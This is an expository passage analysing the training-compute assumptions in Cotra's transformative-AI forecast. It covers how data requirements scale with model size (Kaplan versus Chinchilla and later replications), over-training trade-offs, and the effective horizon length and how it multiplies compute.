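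For the genome anchor itself, Cotra returns to her usual rule, with data points that last about five years on average. Multiplying 2.1 × 10¹⁰ data points by five years and by 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second gives about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, ten times Cotra's median for this anchor. That median corresponds to two to three data points per parameter, which again suggests that K is well below 1,700.

It is doubtful that the rule applies to such a model. The OpenAI team measured ordinary transformers, which perform a few FLOP per parameter for each token. The genome anchor's model would have a parameter count within the range that researchers had tested, but it would perform millions of FLOP per parameter each subjective second. Cotra acknowledges that standard training methods might search this compact space of models poorly. They might have to take a more roundabout path or continue much closer to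 the lowest achievable loss, and in either case data requirements would probably grow faster with model size than they do for today's networks.

### Why data should depend on size at all

In the year after the draft appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, questioned using a scaling law to estimate how much data a brain-sized model would need. Compute-optimal laws describe how to divide a compute budget between model size and training. Evolution had no such budget. Larger brains and longer childhoods had separate drawbacks, which depended on the environment. For all anyone knew, a brain a thousand times smaller with ten times as long to learn would have been better.

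nostalgebraist replied with a plot of the OpenAI team's combined formula, with parameters on one axis, data on the other and lines joining the points of equal loss. The lines are nearly L-shaped. If a model has far more parameters than its data can support, adding still more parameters barely lowers the loss, and the same is true of adding data to a model that is too small.

The formula shows how strong the effect is. With 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, it gives a loss of 1.46. Multiplying the parameters by a thousand and leaving the data alone reduces this to 1.35. Multiplying both by a thousand reduces it to 0.82. (The formula makes no allowance for the fact that some of what people write is unpredictable, so a real model might never reach the last figure.)

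Cotra assumes that a transformative model needs about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If such a model could reach the required performance with much less data than the scaling rule prescribes, a much smaller model could have performed nearly as well, and the assumption would be false. So anyone who accepts her parameter count as a real requirement also has to accept a large data requirement.

nostalgebraist still found it odd to fix the size in advance, because the scaling law then determines how good the model must be without anyone having said what it has to do. The shape of the curves cannot settle whether transformative AI needs the loss that only a brain-sized model can reach. If a higher loss would do, both the parameter count and the data requirement are too high.

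Kokotajlo said his worries were largely dispelled and tried to extend the argument. He reasoned that a brain with about 10¹⁵ synapses must do at least some things that a much smaller network could not. The corner of each L on the plot lay at about one data point per parameter, so he concluded that these tasks would also need 10¹⁵ data points. This was puzzling because a person has lived only about 10⁹ seconds by early adulthood, and so would have to learn from a million data points every second.

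In reply, nostalgebraist argued that the one-to-one ratio resulted from the choice of units. The OpenAI team counted each token as a data point. They could equally have counted each passage of about a thousand tokens that the model processes at once, and the same plot would have implied 10¹² data points for the brain. Kokotajlo tried both units. Counting the roughly 10⁷ bits of sensory input per second gave him 10¹⁶ over a lifetime, more than enough. Counting one data point for each time a neuron could fire at its maximum rate gave a little under 10¹², which he thought roughly matched the passage-based figure.

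The agreement is weak evidence about the brain because there is so much freedom in choosing the unit. nostalgebraist was pessimistic about finding a sensible unit, or even a parameter count, for the brain, and would have preferred an argument from extreme but fairly certain bounds.

Changing the unit of data multiplies every data count by the same factor, so it multiplies K by that factor but does not affect the exponent. Cotra's K comes from text, where a data point is one token, and she applies it unchanged to data points that last an hour, a year or a generation.

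## The 2022 correction to the exponent

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind repeated OpenAI's scaling experiments with larger models. They trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This would change the data exponent in Cotra's formula from 0.8 to 1. Under the new rule, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as OpenAI used.

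### Three ways to find the best size

Like Kaplan's team with its compute-optimal rule, the DeepMind team looked for the model size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget C. If the best size grows as C^a, the data grows as C^(1 − a), and so

D ∝ P^((1 − a) / a)

If the optimal parameter count grows as compute to the power a, then training data grows as parameter count to the power (1 − a)/a. Kaplan's a of 0.73 gives a data exponent of 0.37, and an a of 0.5 gives a data exponent of 1. Cotra's data exponent of 0.8 corresponds to an a of 0.56.

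Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a with three methods:

- They trained each size of model four times, for planned lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. For each of 1,500 compute budgets, they then looked up which run had reached the lowest loss. This gave an a of 0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. At a given budget the loss forms a valley, because small models lack capacity and large ones use up the budget after too few tokens. The lowest points of the valleys gave an a of 0.49.
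- They fitted a formula for the loss to all the results together, which gave an a of 0.46.

The formula was

L(P, D) = E + A / P^m + B / D^n

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, since no model can predict text perfectly. A / P^m is the loss added by limited model size, and B / D^n is the loss added by limited data. Balancing size against data at a fixed compute budget, as Dewey did with Kaplan's formula, gives the lowest loss when m × A / P^m equals n × B / D^n, so the best amount of data grows as P^(m/n).

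The team also tried the fixed-budget method on a public collection of web text, which gave an a of 0.50, and on computer code, which gave 0.53.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had trained its largest language model at the time, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, on 300 billion tokens. According to the new estimates, the best model for the same compute would have had 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla, and the new scaling laws are usually named after it.

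Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. Its loss was also lower on every part of a large text collection, but the team gave this less weight because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which might have included more of the test material. Chinchilla took much less compute to run because it had a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

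This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large. It is weaker evidence about the exponent, because two models trained with the same compute cannot show how the best size changes as compute grows. The rule still relies on the smaller runs for that.

### Why the 2020 exponent was too low

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error in the earlier exponent to the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run to reduce the final loss. Kaplan's team planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and used losses measured partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than they would have been in runs planned to end at that point, so the team underestimated how well short runs could do.

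Two studies in 2024 found that this was not the main cause. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's method and changed one thing at a time, in over 900 runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. The table gives the results on one of the two datasets, with the data exponent each result implies.

| Setup | a | Data exponent |
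|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Last layer's computation included | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Learning rate lowered over each run's own length | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Training settings tuned for each size, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 1.01 |

(The first value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team originally measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for the number of tokens processed between adjustments.)

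When Kaplan's team counted computation, they left out the last layer of the language model, which turns its output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This caused an error of about 10% for the larger models in the reproduction but 90% for the smallest. The team also made the warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, about 1.6 billion tokens long for every model. That was longer than the whole of the best training run for many small models, so they needed extra data just to get through the warm-up. Larger models didn't need this extra data, so the best amount of data appeared to grow slowly, which produced a low data exponent.

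Lowering the learning rate over each run changed the exponent a only from 0.60 to 0.57, although the DeepMind team had thought this step essential. Porian and colleagues obtained 0.50 without lowering the rate.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan's team had excluded the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, from their parameter counts. The table makes up about half of a model with 20 million parameters but a negligible share of one with many billions. Pearce and Song rewrote the DeepMind formula to leave out the embeddings and simulated models across the range of sizes Kaplan's team had used. The simulation gave a value of 0.74 to 0.78 for a, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and found that a was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters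 and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The two studies give different numbers of causes for the errors, but in both, the errors come from small models and shrink as models grow. Kaplan's exponent of 0.37 is therefore unreliable for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

Neither study re-examined the overfitting rule, which has an exponent of 0.74. nostalgebraist suspected that the learning-rate problem had affected that rule too. In the experiments with limited text, runs on the smallest datasets stopped earliest, so their losses would have been the most inflated, and the measured benefit of extra data would have been too large. Correcting this would lower Kaplan's loss exponent for data and bring the ratio of the two loss exponents closer to 1.

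### How firm the corrected exponent is

One of the DeepMind team's three estimates was faulty. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the team's data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, then fitted the loss formula again. The original fit had implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, although the team had used 20. Its error range was also so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind team confirmed that the fit was wrong because their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the published numbers had added to the error.

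The new fit is

L(P, D) = 1.817 + 482 / P^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" estimates a, the exponent relating optimal parameter count to compute, at 0.51. Its fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, in line with the Chinchilla paper's other two methods. The data exponent, which relates optimal training data to parameter count, is 0.348 divided by 0.366, or 0.95. Based on the standard error of a, an 80% interval for the data exponent runs from about 0.87 to 1.04, which includes 1 and narrowly excludes the 2020 report's 0.8.

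Another concern was what DeepMind had counted as a parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' published designs. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts and found about 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then introduced errors on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same factor did not change the exponent, but adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to 40 million, gave values of m from 0.20 to 0.48, which would put the data exponent anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 1.3. Leaving out the embeddings is a similar error, so the finding also helps explain how Kaplan's team could have been so far off.

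The estimate also depends on the choice of training runs. If every run in a study uses 20 tokens per parameter, the size and data terms of the formula shrink together as the model grows, and if m and n are nearly equal, the fit cannot separate the effects of the two terms. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with models of 5 to 77 million parameters. On text from Wikipedia, runs confined to between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter gave an a of 0.36, which corresponds to a data exponent of about 1.8. Runs that varied size and data independently gave an a of 0.68, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5. The second result is not a better estimate, because that fit reduced the unavoidable loss E to zero, but the gap between the two shows that a small study can establish little about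 the exponent.

DeepMind's own runs ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. They comfortably passed a test that Kricheli and colleagues devised to check whether a set of runs can separate the effects of model size and data. Kricheli and colleagues applied the test to 24 published designs, and 13 failed.

Some results still support a value near Cotra's. The Chinese company DeepSeek measured an a of 0.578 on one dataset, which implies a data exponent of 0.73, and attributed this to the high quality of the text. Porian and colleagues measured an a of 0.52 on the same dataset and suggested that DeepSeek had repeated some of its data. Other evidence supports a data exponent above 1. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew more slowly at their highest budgets than a power law predicts, and they warned that they might still be overestimating the best size.

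The formula itself may also need changing. *Skaling* (2026) combines DeepMind's exponents with an interaction between size and data like the one in Kaplan's formula. On one large grid of runs, the combined formula cut the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds, but for the most distant predictions the improvement was only about 6%. Cotra's extrapolation is very distant, since her transformative model has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the DeepMind fits.

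An exponent of about 1 is therefore well supported for ordinary language models that see their training text only once, and 0.37 is wrong. Extrapolating from Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter to a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters gives about 7 tokens per parameter with an exponent of 0.87 and about 28 with an exponent of 1.04.

### The effect on the forecast

When nostalgebraist posted the DeepMind paper to the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, the researcher Jacob Hilton estimated its effect on the report's forecast. If a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current models, raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the data needed to train it, and therefore the compute, by 100,000^0.2, or 10. Hilton thought this would move the forecasted date back by a few years, to the extent that one relies on the neural network anchors.

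Cotra's other assumptions support that estimate. Under them, falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets double the compute a project can afford, relative to the requirement, about every nine months. A tenfold increase in the requirement then delays the date when a project can afford it by two to three years, or by about four years once budgets stop growing.

The size of the correction also depends on K. With an exponent of 1, leaving K at 1,700 would mean 1,700 data points per parameter, 85 times DeepMind's ratio, so K has to fall to about 20. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would then need 6 × 10¹⁵ data points. That is nine times the number in Cotra's worked example, 50 times what her rule gives if K is chosen to match GPT-3, and about 200 times the number implied by her short-horizon median. Hilton's factor of 10 is therefore at the low end of this range.

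For models with fewer than about four billion parameters, the correction lowers the data requirement instead of raising it. A model with the genome anchor's 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters would need 1.5 × 10¹⁰ data points, about 30% fewer than Cotra's worked rule gives.

All these factors come from using 0.8 as a single value for the exponent. Cotra used a distribution that already included 1, as nostalgebraist noted, so replacing it with a narrow one around 1 would move her median by less than these factors. It would also remove most of the cases in which little data is enough, and those cases contribute to the chance of an early date.

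Cotra accepted the correction in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, writing that DeepMind's work had shown that data should scale in direct proportion to parameters. A commenter replied that the post still did not account for a major update from Chinchilla against the neural network timelines.

### A more efficient method that delays the forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo objected to Hilton's conclusion. He argued that DeepMind's discovery should bring transformative AI closer, because it showed that developers were wasting compute and could reach any given level of performance with less of it than anyone had thought.

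nostalgebraist agreed that it should, unless developers ran short of data, but pointed out that it makes the report's date later, because Cotra fixed the model's size in advance. The forecast is always waiting for a "sufficiently expensive model", however good the cheaper ones become. A discovery that favours small models trained on more data leaves P where it was and raises the amount of data. (Other kinds of progress would not have this effect. If someone found a way for a model of a given size to learn from less data, K would fall and the date would come forward.)

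Kokotajlo answered that, for the neural network anchors, the discovery should lower the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. At 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a best ratio of about 12 tokens per parameter. The table compares Cotra's worked example with two ways of applying the correction.

| Case | Parameters | Data points | Training compute |
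|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's worked example | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Same size, compute-optimal data | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 5.6 |
| Same loss, compute-optimal size and data | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.8 |

The correction makes training take more than five times as much compute if model size stays the same, but slightly less if the loss stays the same, because the model is then about a third as large. The exact figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The direction of the change at a fixed loss does not, because a compute-optimal split between model size and data by definition needs no more compute than Cotra's split to reach the same loss.

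Kokotajlo's version seems better, because whether a model is transformative depends on what it can do. But it gives up the main attraction of Cotra's method, which is that she can take the model's size from biology without knowing what loss a transformative model needs to reach.

Hilton doubted that the saving was large enough to bring the real date much closer. He thought that would require a discovery worth several years of progress beyond what was already expected, and that this one came nowhere near it. The same formula supports his view, since it implies that a model with 46 billion parameters, trained on 0.9 trillion tokens, would match Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. Cotra's forecast already allowed for a saving of about this size every two to three years.

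### Training past the optimum

Developers soon began training models on more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that serves a model to millions of people must also pay to run it, and that cost grows with the number of parameters. The company can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer, which is called over-training.

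Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested whether scaling laws still hold in these conditions. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at ratios of 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. As compute grew, the avoidable part of the loss fell at about the same rate at every ratio. A higher ratio only made the loss somewhat worse for a given amount of compute. They used small runs to correctly predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times more compute than those runs.

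The table shows the approximate trade-off under the refitted formula from Besiroglu and colleagues. Each row describes a model with the same predicted loss as Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 0.8 trillion | 6 | 1.1 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 |
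| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 5.2 |

Halving the size of the model raises the cost of training by only 30% and halves the cost of running it. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the extra training pays for itself once the model has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users. Halving the size again is much more expensive, and below about 11 billion parameters no amount of data would be enough. (The last row goes well beyond the ratios DeepMind tested.)

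The compute-optimal ratio is the right one for Cotra's purpose because she wanted the smallest amount of compute that would be enough, and over-training always uses more. But the ratio is only a recommendation for how to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and data. A developer could train a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters on 2, 20 or 200 tokens per parameter. Training on 200 would take a hundred times as much compute as training on 2, and deciding which amount is enough requires a target for the model's performance.

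## Effective horizon length and why it multiplies training compute

The data rule gives the number of data points but not how long each one lasts. A person reads a token in about a third of a second, but for a model that runs a company, one data point could be a year of trading followed by a single figure for profit. Cotra used the effective horizon length, H, to convert data points into time. She called it her biggest source of uncertainty and thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible.

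### From data points to seconds of experience

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, quotes the full definition. H is the amount of data, in subjective seconds, that the model must process on average before one can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model improved or worsened its performance.

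In next-word prediction, a model gets feedback at every token. Epoch AI suggests that if a model answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, its horizon might be the length of the sentence. A model that ran a company for a year and learned only from the profit would process about 110 million tokens at human reading speed before it got any feedback. It would then have to learn from one number which of the year's decisions had been good.

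H multiplies total training compute because the model has to run for H subjective seconds to get through each data point. At the central F of 10¹⁶, a one-second data point takes 10¹⁶ FLOP, and a one-year data point takes 3 × 10²³, about three times as much as AlphaStar's whole training run. The worked example needs 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points in either case. They add up to 20 million years of experience at one second each, or 650 trillion years (nearly 50,000 times the age of the universe) at one year each.

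This calculation assumes that a model needs as many data points when each lasts a year as when each is a single token. A model could learn from much more than the final profit during a year of running a company, so the number needed could be much smaller. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes a later experiment in which the number of samples needed was a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon, which implies less compute than simple multiplication.

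But profit depends partly on luck, and one year may not show whether a small change to the model helped. The definition allows for this, as Cotra lists random outcomes, scarce or biased feedback, and rare but very important kinds of input among the things that can lengthen H. In her examples, though, she usually sets H to roughly the length of one attempt at the task.

H makes most sense as a comparison with text. It measures how long the model has to run to get feedback as informative as one token provides. A strict reading of the definition would give much larger values, since it takes thousands of matches to detect a change that raises a game player's chance of winning from 50% to 51%. But a single token can't show whether a change helped a language model either, and K, which comes from text, already includes the many tokens needed to average out that noise.

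H describes the problem a model trains on. It differs from the "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports, which is the amount of human labour a finished model can replace with a 50% success rate.

### Three bands

Cotra splits the range of H into three bands, each covering a factor of 1,000, and admits that the division is somewhat arbitrary. The bottom of the range is close to the horizon of the shortest problems researchers worked on in 2020. The top, 32 years, is longer than people in the ancestral environment took to grow up and have children.

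Within each band her distribution is log-uniform, so every factor of ten has the same probability. In the short band, H is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 seconds as between 100 and 1,000. The median is the square root of the product of the band's endpoints, so the short band's median is √(1 × 1,000), or about 32 seconds.

The last column of the table uses the formula with central values and a K of 1,700.

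| Band | Range of H in subjective seconds | Median H | Median FLOP in Part 3 | FLOP by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 (17 minutes) | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 2 × 10³² |
| Medium | 1,000 to 10⁶ (12 days) | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| Long | 10⁶ to 10⁹ (32 years) | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 2 × 10³⁸ |

The text of Part 3 starts the long band at 8.8 hours, which is the median of the medium band. This must be a mistake, because a band from 8.8 hours to 32 years would cover a factor of about 30,000, and its median would be about two months instead of a year. Epoch AI also starts the long band at 10⁶ seconds.

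The median FLOP estimates also look odd. The bands differ only in H, and each band's H values are 1,000 times those of the band below, so the medians should also rise by a factor of 1,000 from one band to the next. Cotra's medians rise by a factor of about 3,000, while Epoch AI gives medians of 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷, which rise by a factor of about 300.

Rounding would explain both sets of figures. If the true medians are 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷, the first and last fall about halfway between powers of ten on a logarithmic scale. Cotra would have rounded the first down and the last up, and Epoch AI would have done the opposite. When Cotra gave Filan the range of 10³¹ to 10³⁸, she added "very roughly speaking".

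If so, the hand calculation is too high by the same factor of six or seven in all three bands, rather than by 20 in one band and 2 in another. Lowering K from 1,700 to about 260 would remove the difference, and 260 is close to the 300 that fits GPT-3's training run.

### The argument for long horizons

Cotra thought that models trained on short problems could automate more than 5% of economically valuable work, or make it much more efficient. One of her examples is customer service, where a call lasts a few minutes, so H should be a few minutes at most. She guessed it would be much shorter, because much of the difficulty is writing sensible English and a good reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. She expected the same approach to work for scheduling meetings, finding citations, routine coding and factory jobs such as tying knots.

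She doubted this would be enough for a transformative model. To speed up economic growth tenfold, a single model would have to take over a wide range of jobs or accelerate research into some other transformative technology by much more than tenfold. In either case, it would keep encountering problems that its training data did not cover. In research, people would also be too slow to teach it. She concluded that the model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does.

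Ordinary training is far less efficient than that. Professional StarCraft players practise for a few years, while AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years and OpenAI's Dota 2 player needed 7,000. The usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, makes the same simple kind of adjustment after every data point, whereas a person can reason about what a particular mistake implies. Researchers had used the algorithm for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra thought they were unlikely to write one by hand that learned as well as people do. She expected them to rely instead on meta-learning, in which developers train a model to learn.

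H is then the time it takes to tell which of two similar models learns better. Cotra looked to natural selection for an estimate, since it had produced animals that learn well. Dogs, for instance, can learn over months to guide blind people or herd sheep. She thought selection had probably improved brains' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting several months or years on average. So she took months or years as her default for H, though she said the true value could be much lower.

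Unlike her evolution anchor, this argument uses evolution only to set the length of a data point. The number of data points still comes from the scaling rule.

The step from generation length to H seems the weakest in the argument. Natural selection could favour a better learner only through its survival and offspring, which took a lifetime to show. An engineer can choose a quicker test, such as giving two models an hour with an unfamiliar game and comparing their scores. In her discussion of the evolution anchor, Cotra notes that reproductive success was often a very noisy signal and that artificial environments could test for the desired behaviour much more cleanly. A long horizon is more convincing if the ability that matters takes a long time to show. For example, scores from an hour with a game may be a poor predictor of which model will be the better scientist after two years in a laboratory.

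Cotra also described what long-horizon training might look like. Many copies of a model would compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. She hoped that this rivalry would favour general intelligence, as rivalry between people may have done in human evolution. OpenAI had tried something similar on a very small scale, with teams of agents playing hide-and-seek in a simple simulation. The agents developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them. A model could also train without competition, by spending a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, after which a person would judge the result.

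Such a model would have to run much faster than a person thinks, or training would take too long. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-year episode takes about nine hours. If developers had to wait for an episode to finish before each parameter update, 10,000 updates would take ten years, however many episodes ran in parallel. The formula counts only FLOP, so it leaves out this limit. People could also give feedback on only a tiny part of the data. AI Futures Project makes the related point that an AI in a data centre cannot practise real long-horizon tasks, such as founding a company or fighting a war, a billion times a day.

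### Ways to shorten the horizon

Developers don't have to wait for the consequences of an action if they can judge it another way. They can train a model to imitate experts, or ask people to reward actions that are likely to turn out well. Cotra compares this to raising small children, who brush their teeth for an adult's immediate approval, although the benefit comes years later. Recognising a good action can be easier than producing one, so a modest number of human judgements could train a small reward model, a network that predicts how much people would approve of an action. The reward model could then supply feedback for the much larger model. This depends on people being able to recognise a good long-term decision early. If they can't, the feedback is biased, which lengthens H in Cotra's definition.

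A long decision can also consist of short steps. Someone who sells a company can usually explain the choice as a chain of reasons, each of which takes moments to think through. Cotra suggests training a model on single steps, letting it chain many of them to reach a decision, and then training it to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way. It searched through many possible moves for a better one than its network first suggested, then trained the network to imitate the result.

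Some skills may carry over from short problems to long ones with no extra training. Cotra thought a large enough model trained on sums of increasing length would probably learn the rules of arithmetic and could then handle sums of any length. She expected planning to carry over to some extent too, since people can plan for periods much longer than a generation.

Other valuable work already has a horizon of hours or days. A venture capitalist, for example, researches companies one at a time and decides whether to invest in each. Law, medicine and consulting also involve many separate cases. A model that handled individual cases very well could be worth a great deal even if it could not maintain a professional relationship for ten years.

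Sometimes a model can finish its work long before the outcome is clear. If it designs a bridge in a week and engineers simulate how the bridge holds up over 50 years, only the week counts towards H. The simulation also takes computation, but Cotra expected it to take much less than running the model.

Developers could combine these methods, and people could make up for whatever the model still did badly. Cotra gave the medium band more weight than either of the others because she thought such methods could plausibly shorten a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude. To reach the short band, the methods would have to shorten it by five or six.

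She also thought it would take time to build the tools and expertise to use the methods fully, so a horizon of a few minutes was more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely over time. Her model uses the same probabilities for every year, so it overestimates the compute needed in later years, unless her separate allowance for algorithmic progress already covers the improvement.

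### When training mixes several horizons

Most tasks involve skills with different horizons. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a match and strategy over the whole match. A language model learns grammar from neighbouring words, but needs much longer stretches of text to learn that a character's name should stay the same throughout a novel. H is an average over all the data points, so it depends on how many each skill requires.

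Cotra illustrates this with an agent that has to control a complicated body. It gets a reward of 1 if it moves left for 10,000 time steps and nothing otherwise. Learning to move at all is hard, but the agent gets feedback within one step. Learning which way to go has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but the rule is simple and may need very few examples. If the agent needs N data points to learn to move and M to learn the direction, then

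H = (N × 1 + M × 10⁴) / (N + M)

If N and M are equal, H is about 5,000 steps. If 1% of the data points are long, H is still about 101 steps, and it falls to 2 only when one data point in 10,000 is long. Data points that last L times as long as the short ones make up most of the total length unless they are rarer than about one in L. If one-year tasks are mixed with one-second tasks, that threshold is about one in 30 million.

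The AI Futures Project guesses that AI training consists of maybe 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Suppose these are percentages of data points, and that a data point lasts one second in the first category, ten minutes in the second and ten hours in the third. The effective horizon length, H, is then about seven minutes, and the 1% category accounts for 87% of it.

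OpenAI's Dota 2 player offers some evidence that skills that play out over a long time can be learned from few examples. A typical match takes about 20 minutes, but the system became a strong player with a horizon of only about two minutes. Reinforcement learning systems usually give later rewards less weight, which limits how far ahead they plan. The system's fast combat was good enough to make up for its mediocre strategy. Cotra thought strategy might have taken up a smaller share of its parameters, but warned that it is very hard to tell how much of a network's capacity is used for a particular skill, or whether the question makes sense.

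Cotra had heard three views about how the horizons would average out for a transformative model. On one view, nearly all the training compute goes to predicting what comes next, which gives the model general concepts that it can apply to many tasks after very little further training. Suppose a developer trains a model for 6.5 × 10¹⁴ subjective seconds on prediction and for another 1% of that time on tasks that take a year each. The extra training provides only about 200,000 examples, so this view is right only if that is enough for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

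On another view, perhaps 1% or 10% of the data points have to involve long tasks, especially learning complicated new skills over months or years. If those tasks last a year, H is at least 3.7 days at 1% and five weeks at 10%. Dividing the data points equally among ten horizons, from one second to 10⁹ seconds with each ten times the last, gives an H of about 3.5 years. At 1%, 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points would include 6.5 trillion year-long tasks, about 30 million times the 200,000 above.

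The genome anchor offers a way to choose a number in between. Cotra was quite sceptical that researchers could soon build a model with as few parameters as the genome has bytes. She found it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how much a normal network has to learn over long horizons. If the genome anchor's 2.1 × 10¹⁰ data points of five years each are part of a total of 6.5 × 10¹⁴, H comes to about 85 minutes, in the medium band.

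The third view is that longer horizons need progressively less data because skills carry over from shorter ones, though imperfectly. Cotra models this with a single number, q. A share q of the data points has a horizon of one second, a share q of the remainder has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on. After nine such steps, everything left over has a horizon of 10⁹ seconds. The average is

H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 10²(1 − q)² + … + 10⁸(1 − q)⁸] + 10⁹(1 − q)⁹

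With q at 0.2, each term in the square brackets is eight times the one before. The bracketed sum multiplied by q is 3.8 million seconds, and the last term, 8⁹, is 134.2 million, for a total of 138 million seconds, or 4.4 years. With q at 0.8, each term is twice the one before. The bracketed sum multiplied by q is 409 seconds, and the last term, 2⁹, is 512, for a total of 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes.

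| q | Data points with a horizon of 10⁹ seconds | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 7 | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 1 in 500 | 25 days |
| 0.7 | 1 in 50,000 | 7.4 hours |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds |

Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces H, and therefore training compute, by a factor of 150,000. H stays in the range of seconds only if q is at least about 0.9, so that nine-tenths of the data can go to the shortest skills, nine-tenths of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. A set of 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, even with q at 0.8, would include more than 300 million that last 32 years each.

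Cotra began her investigation favouring the view that long tasks would dominate and ended it very uncertain. The people she spoke to had different intuitions about this question, which seemed to be an important reason they disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive.

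## Evidence for and against the horizon-length assumption

In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to the horizon length H, so a task with a thousand times the horizon takes a thousand times as much compute to learn. Three OpenAI researchers, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), tested this on a small scale in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, which examined whether the scaling laws for language models also hold for reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they lengthened the horizon and counted how many more examples the system needed.

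### Scaling laws without a loss

A language model's loss falls smoothly with more training, but game scores often rise unevenly. In the shooting game StarPilot, a player gets one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. Reaching an average score of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more skill, so fitting a power law to the scores would make no sense.

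Hilton and colleagues therefore measured performance in units of compute. A player's intrinsic performance is the smallest amount of compute that would train a model of any size, from the same family, to the same score. With this measure, the results fitted a formula much like the one Kaplan's team had used for text:

I^(−b) = (P₀ / P)^m + (D₀ / D)^n

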